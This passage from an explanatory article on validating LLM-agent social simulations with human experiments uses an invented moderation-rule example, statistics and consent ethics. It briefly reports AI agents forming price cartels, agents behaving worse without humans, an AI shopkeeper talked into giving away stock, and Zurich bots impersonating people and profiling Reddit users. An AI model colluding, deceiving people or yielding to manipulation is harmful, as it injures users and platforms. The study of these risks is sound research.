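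### The gap in safety evidence

When researchers have tested findings with people, the findings have been about social dynamics far more often than about safety. Most of the eight cases concern coordination, cooperation or creativity. The case with simulated customers comes closest to a safety test, because the same method can check whether a customer can talk an agent into breaking the rules.

The towns in Emergence World contained no people, and neither did the simulated market in which Claude models formed price cartels, so those results show only what agents do among themselves. On the roads, agents behaved worst when no humans were present, and groups that were half human showed no measurable harm. People might likewise restrain agents that steal or collude, but they might also make matters worse, as Anthropic's staff did when they persuaded the AI shopkeeper to give away stock.

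The difficulty is partly ethical, because an experimenter can pay people to choose a road but can't expose them to real fraud or violence. Experimenters could use small sums of money or invented private data instead, which could at least show whether adding people makes the harmful behaviour more or less common.

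## How to judge a sandbox finding and test it with people

Suppose a team simulates a social platform with 100 language-model agents and tries out a moderation rule. Once three members have reported a post, the software hides it from everyone who has not yet seen it until a moderator checks it. A false claim reaches 40 agents on average without the rule and 20 with it. The team would like to tell a real platform that the rule halves the spread of false claims. The example is invented, but the steps for judging it apply to any sandbox finding:

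1. State the claim, and say whether it concerns direction, size, ranking or mechanism.
2. Decide whether the agents stand in for people or will take part themselves.
3. Ask for a robustness audit.
4. Compare the agents with people on averages, spread and decision rules.
5. List what people could do that the agents could not.
6. Run a hybrid experiment.
7. If a mistake would be costly, run a field trial in stages.

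The early steps are cheap, and a finding that fails one of them may not be worth the cost of the later ones.

### The claim and its use

The claim that the rule "halves the spread" gives the size of an effect, and the platform may need to know less than that. To choose between this rule and a warning label, it only needs to know which works better. To decide whether to use the rule at all, it needs to know the direction of the effect and have some idea of whether the effect justifies the moderators' time. Before collecting any data from people, the team should write down the smallest effect that would make the rule worth having. It should also say what happens to true claims, since a rule that hid half of all posts at random would slow false claims too.

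If the platform's members are people, the 100 agents stand in for them. If a third of its accounts will be AI agents, the simulation is also evidence about how those agents will behave, so it should use the models and prompts those accounts will run on.

### Auditing the rule

The TRAILS list described earlier covers what to vary, and the PIMMUR principles cover whether the prompt reveals the experiment. Li and Tao add that, because a moderation rule works by changing what people see, the simulation's software has to remove reported posts from the agents' feeds. If the prompt merely tells agents that the platform hides reported posts, any effect comes from their reaction to that sentence.

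A negative control can separate the effect of hiding posts from the effect of reading about the rule. In the control, agents read about the rule but the software hides nothing. If the spread still halves, hiding posts was not the cause.

Li and Tao also warn against confusing the existence of information with agents' awareness of it. If the prompt describes the false claim to all 100 agents at the start, the claim has already spread. The simulation's size also matters, because on a large platform a rare subgroup or a few well-connected accounts can start a cascade that a sample of 100 would miss.

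### Comparing averages, spread and decisions

As with the shared fund described earlier, a matching average is not enough for the three-report rule. Suppose 100 members see every false post and file an average of two reports per post. If each member independently has a 2% chance of reporting a post, it gets three or more reports 32% of the time. If two members report every post and the other 98 report none, the average is still two, but the rule never takes effect.

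Researchers often don't check whether agents' behaviour varies as much as people's. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 simulation papers. Fourteen compared agents with people or with published human results. All fourteen checked averages, but only nine checked how much behaviour varied, and most of those found less variety among agents than among people. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards the most typical response, which produces what they call an "average persona".

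Agreement on whether an effect exists can mislead too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model with both rates would produce an effect about equally often whether or not people had shown one, so the team could learn almost nothing from its result. The two maximums may come from different models, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. The models also tended to exaggerate the size of effects, so if the sandbox shows a halving, the team should expect a smaller reduction among people.

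Comparing decision rules takes more detailed data. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 748 people in groups of four discuss a task, say how willing they were to lead, and elect a leader. They then gave models the participants' profiles and discussions and asked for the same decisions. When people could see each other's names and genders, they elected men 64% of the time, although men did no better at the task. A group can miss its best candidate because that person does not stand or because the others vote for someone else, and Qian and colleagues measured both errors. Gemini reproduced the human pattern of errors. Claude was a worse stand-in for people because it chose better leaders than they did.

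For the moderation rule, the equivalent data would show who reports posts and what prompts them to do it. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) finds that models simulating susceptibility to misinformation give people's attitudes too much weight and neglect their social networks, which suggests checking the sandbox for the same errors.

### How far researchers would trust the result

Anthis and colleagues are the optimists in this debate. Li and Tao attribute to them the view that sufficiently humanlike agents would be enough, and reject it. Even accurate copies of every member would give the wrong answer on a platform with the wrong feed, penalties or timing.

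Wu and colleagues want the population of agents to vary as much as people do, though they do not require each agent to resemble a person. If the agents match people on average but lack their variety, Wu and colleagues would still allow qualitative claims about the group. By that standard, the team could say that the rule slows false claims, but not that it halves them. Li and Tao would not accept a matching average as sufficient evidence even for the qualitative claim, and would ask for tests of the mechanism.

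The stricter view is right for this rule, because a population with the correct average might never produce the three reports that trigger it. Wu and colleagues would probably agree, since they ask for a check of variety whenever a question involves a tipping point, such as this three-report threshold.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, sort the uses of language-model agents by how much they can support:

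- Serious games and role-play, where a believable character is enough, are a good use.
- Exploring hypotheses is defensible if the pattern survives new random seeds, reworded prompts and other models, and if data could prove it wrong.
- Explaining a cause requires a model with explicit rules in which the language model handles only a limited part. It also has to explain more than simple rules would.
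- Precise forecasts have no adequate support at present.

"Halves the spread" belongs in the last group. Taillandier and colleagues also warn that the remedy Li and Tao favour, a carefully specified environment, can lend credibility to agents whose behaviour nobody has checked. They call this "physics washing". Li and Tao accept that an explicit environment does not guarantee a valid simulation, but reply that leaving it out only moves the assumptions into the prompt, where they are harder to inspect.

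Others doubt that more realism is the right aim. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, argue that agents can become too detailed and expressive for a model, whose purpose is to simplify. The position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* accepts that models can predict human results well, but adds that the same prediction can come from recalling training data, obeying the prompt or real interaction between agents. For a simulation to count as evidence, it argues, researchers must state and test the assumptions that would distinguish these explanations.

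Hullman and colleagues favour correcting the simulation with human data, a method called statistical calibration. The simplest version takes the model's average over a large simulated sample and adds its average error on a smaller sample of real people. Suppose 2,000 simulated members share a false post 30% of the time. The model predicts that 33% of 200 real people will share it, but 42% do. The prediction is 9 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 30% plus 9 points, or 39%.

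This removes the model's bias if the 200 people represent the intended population. It improves on a survey of the 200 alone only when the model's errors vary less than people's answers do, and Hullman and colleagues warn that the gain may be modest. The method also assumes independent observations. Members of a network influence each other, so calibrating an estimate of how a claim spreads would require outcomes from whole groups of people, which the team does not have yet.

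### Looking for a way round the rule

The agents in the sandbox could post, repost, reply, report or stay silent. People could also copy a hidden claim into a screenshot, move to a private chat, or treat a post's disappearance as proof of a cover-up. Three friends, or one person with three agents, could report every true post they dislike.

Some people might leave the conversation. *How online toxicity silences the majority and fuels power users* (Petrova, 2026) describes a four-week experiment on Reddit in which perceived hostility made most people write less and the most active members write more. A moderation rule that felt hostile could divide a community in the same way, but a simulation in which every agent posts at a fixed rate could not show this split.

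Paying a few people to spend an afternoon trying to defeat the rule would probably add to the list. The software for the hybrid experiment then has to allow the most important actions on it. If the software has no private messages, the experiment can't show whether false claims move into them.

### Agent share and disclosure in one experiment

Groups of 12 are easier to recruit than groups of 100. Before people join, the team should rerun the simulation with 12 agents, or it may mistake the effect of a smaller group for the effect of people. It can then vary the agent share and whether AI accounts carry a label:

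| Agents | People | Agent share | What people learn in the labelled groups | What people learn in the unlabelled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0% | Every AI account has a label, and they see none | Some members may be AI |
| 3 | 9 | 25% | Which three members are AI | Some members may be AI |
| 6 | 6 | 50% | Which six members are AI | Some members may be AI |
| 9 | 3 | 75% | Which nine members are AI | Some members may be AI |
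| 12 | 0 | 100% | – | – |

That makes nine kinds of group, and each must be tested with and without the moderation rule. The groups with 0% agents show whether the rule works among people and whether suspecting that agents are present changes anything. The groups with 100% agents allow a comparison with the sandbox. The mixed groups are needed because the road and tangram experiments showed that the result for a mixture can lie far from a straight line between the results at 0% and 100%.

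People may overlook a label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a German experiment in which only about 42% of those who read the AI-labelled version of a nutrition text said that it had mentioned a source. The team should therefore ask people afterwards which members they thought were AI. It should still analyse everyone in the condition they were assigned to, because people who notice labels may differ from those who don't.

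### Why the number of groups matters most

Once one member shares a false claim, the other 11 are more likely to see it. Their results are therefore not 12 separate pieces of evidence. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how alike members of the same group are compared with members of different groups. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction for groups of *m* people:

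design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*

With 12 people per group and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3. Ten such groups contain 120 people but provide only as much information as 120 / 4.3 ≈ 28 independent people. Making the groups larger adds little. A group of 12 provides as much information as 2.8 independent people, a group of 100 as much as 3.3, and no group can provide more than 1 / 0.3 = 3.33.

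A correlation of 0.3 is high for a classroom, where *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0.00 and 0.20. But people in a network experiment react to each other throughout the session, whereas students mostly take tests on their own.

The simplest solution is to give each group one score, such as the number of members who shared the false claim, and to compare groups. The number of groups needed in each of two arms is then

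*n* = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference to be detected, measured in between-group standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, *n* = 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 = 62.7, so each arm needs about 63 groups. With 12 people in each group, two arms need 1,512 people.

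Suppose that without the rule a false claim reaches 6 of 12 people on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between groups. Half a standard deviation is 1.2 people. If the rule halved the claim's reach, the difference would be 3 people, or 1.25 standard deviations, and about a dozen groups per arm would be enough to detect it. A team that trusted its simulation might run only that many groups and miss a smaller effect that was still worth having.

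Dropouts also increase the number of people a study must recruit. Qian and colleagues had to discard a whole group of four whenever one member failed to finish, and they kept 748 of the 824 people who enrolled. At the same individual dropout rate, about a quarter of groups of 12 would be lost, so a team would have to start about 170 groups to finish with 126. Replacing dropouts with agents would change the share of agents in the group.

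The number of comparisons also affects how many people the experiment needs. Putting 63 groups in every arm that includes people would take 7,560 people. Because each group counts towards several comparisons, the team can estimate the rule's average effect with far fewer. But detecting whether labels change that effect by half a standard deviation takes 504 groups in total, four times as many as detecting a half-standard-deviation effect of the rule itself. Most teams would do better to test only one or two agent shares, close to what the platform expects, with enough groups for each.

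### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Sometimes the platform's operators hope to find no difference, for instance that the rule works equally well with and without labels. A non-significant result doesn't establish this, because a very small experiment will rarely produce a significant result even when there is a real difference.

The starting assumption in an equivalence test is that there is a difference large enough to matter, and the data have to rule it out. The team first sets a margin, the largest difference it would be willing to ignore, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside that margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one in each direction, each at the 5% level.

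Suppose the team will ignore a difference of less than one person in 12 between labelled and unlabelled groups:

| Groups per arm | Difference (people) | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 | −1.4 to 1.8 | Undecided |
| 63 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | Equivalent |
| 195 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | A real difference, but too small to matter |

If labels made no difference, the team would need about 99 groups per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within this margin, so neither 12 nor 63 is a safe number to plan on. The team also has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any result counts as "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough.

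### Consent and the Zurich experiment

A hybrid experiment with unlabelled agents withholds information from the people taking part, and this can go very badly. Researchers at the University of Zurich put AI bots into r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions, without telling its users or moderators. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

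A separate AI searched users' posting histories for their age, race, gender, location and politics, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The AI's prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. Their point about disclosure has some merit, since people who know about an experiment may be more suspicious than usual, and real manipulators don't announce themselves. But the university's ethics committee had given them nonbinding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish its results. The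 moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

Most hybrid experiments can avoid this conflict by asking participants to consent to incomplete information. Participants agree in advance that some members may be AI and that they will learn which ones at the end. The experiment then can't measure how entirely unsuspecting people behave, but that matters little when testing a moderation rule. Where full consent would spoil the design, the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, requires that any undisclosed risks be no more than minimal.

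*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) borrows further conditions from medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Researchers should show that no safer method would answer the question, involve the community early, let people withdraw without penalty and protect third parties. A false claim can spread beyond the experiment, as an infection can, if a participant repeats it to a friend. The team could use invented claims about a fictional town and correct them at the end of each session.

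### A field trial in stages

An hour-long experiment can't show whether people learn to abuse the reporting button over several months. If the platform is large enough for that to matter, the next step is a trial with real communities that have agreed to take part.

In the first stage, the software only records which posts it would have hidden. Nobody's feed changes, but moderators can count how many of those posts were true. Next, the platform switches the rule on in a random half of the volunteering communities and compares them with the rest. It randomizes communities rather than individual users because users in the same community affect each other. Before each stage, the platform sets a limit, such as a maximum share of hidden posts that turn out to be true. It stops the test if the rule exceeds that limit and adds more communities if it doesn't.

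### What each level of evidence supports about safety

The moderation rule is a safety measure, and the agents on the platform could cause harm, for instance by filing false reports together. The evidence supports different claims about the rule and the agents.

| Evidence | About the rule | About harm from agents |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation | It halved the spread among these agents in this set-up | If agents filed false reports together, they are capable of it |
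| Audited simulation | The effect does not depend on one prompt or model | Nor does the harm |
| Simulation that matches people on averages, spread and decisions | It is a reasonable forecast for people in similar conditions | Little more, since matching people says nothing about the agents that will take part |
| Hybrid experiment | It worked, or did not, at the tested agent shares and labels | How often harm occurred with people present, and whether they reduced it or made it worse |
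| Staged field trial | It worked in these communities over this period | How often anyone detected harm there |

Finding harm is more informative than failing to find it. A single well-documented case of agents coordinating false reports shows that the problem is real, and a developer can start fixing it without waiting for an experiment with people. If no such case appears in 63 groups, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6% of groups, at 95% confidence. On a platform with 10,000 similar communities, that would be about 460. The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to cause the failure, but an attacker will look for conditions that the experiment left out.

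The developers can therefore say that they observed no coordinated false reports and give the upper limit, along with the models, agent shares and permitted actions they tested. They can't shorten this to "the agents are safe". If the accounts later switch to a new model, the results from all-human groups remain valid, but the team has to repeat the tests that included agents.
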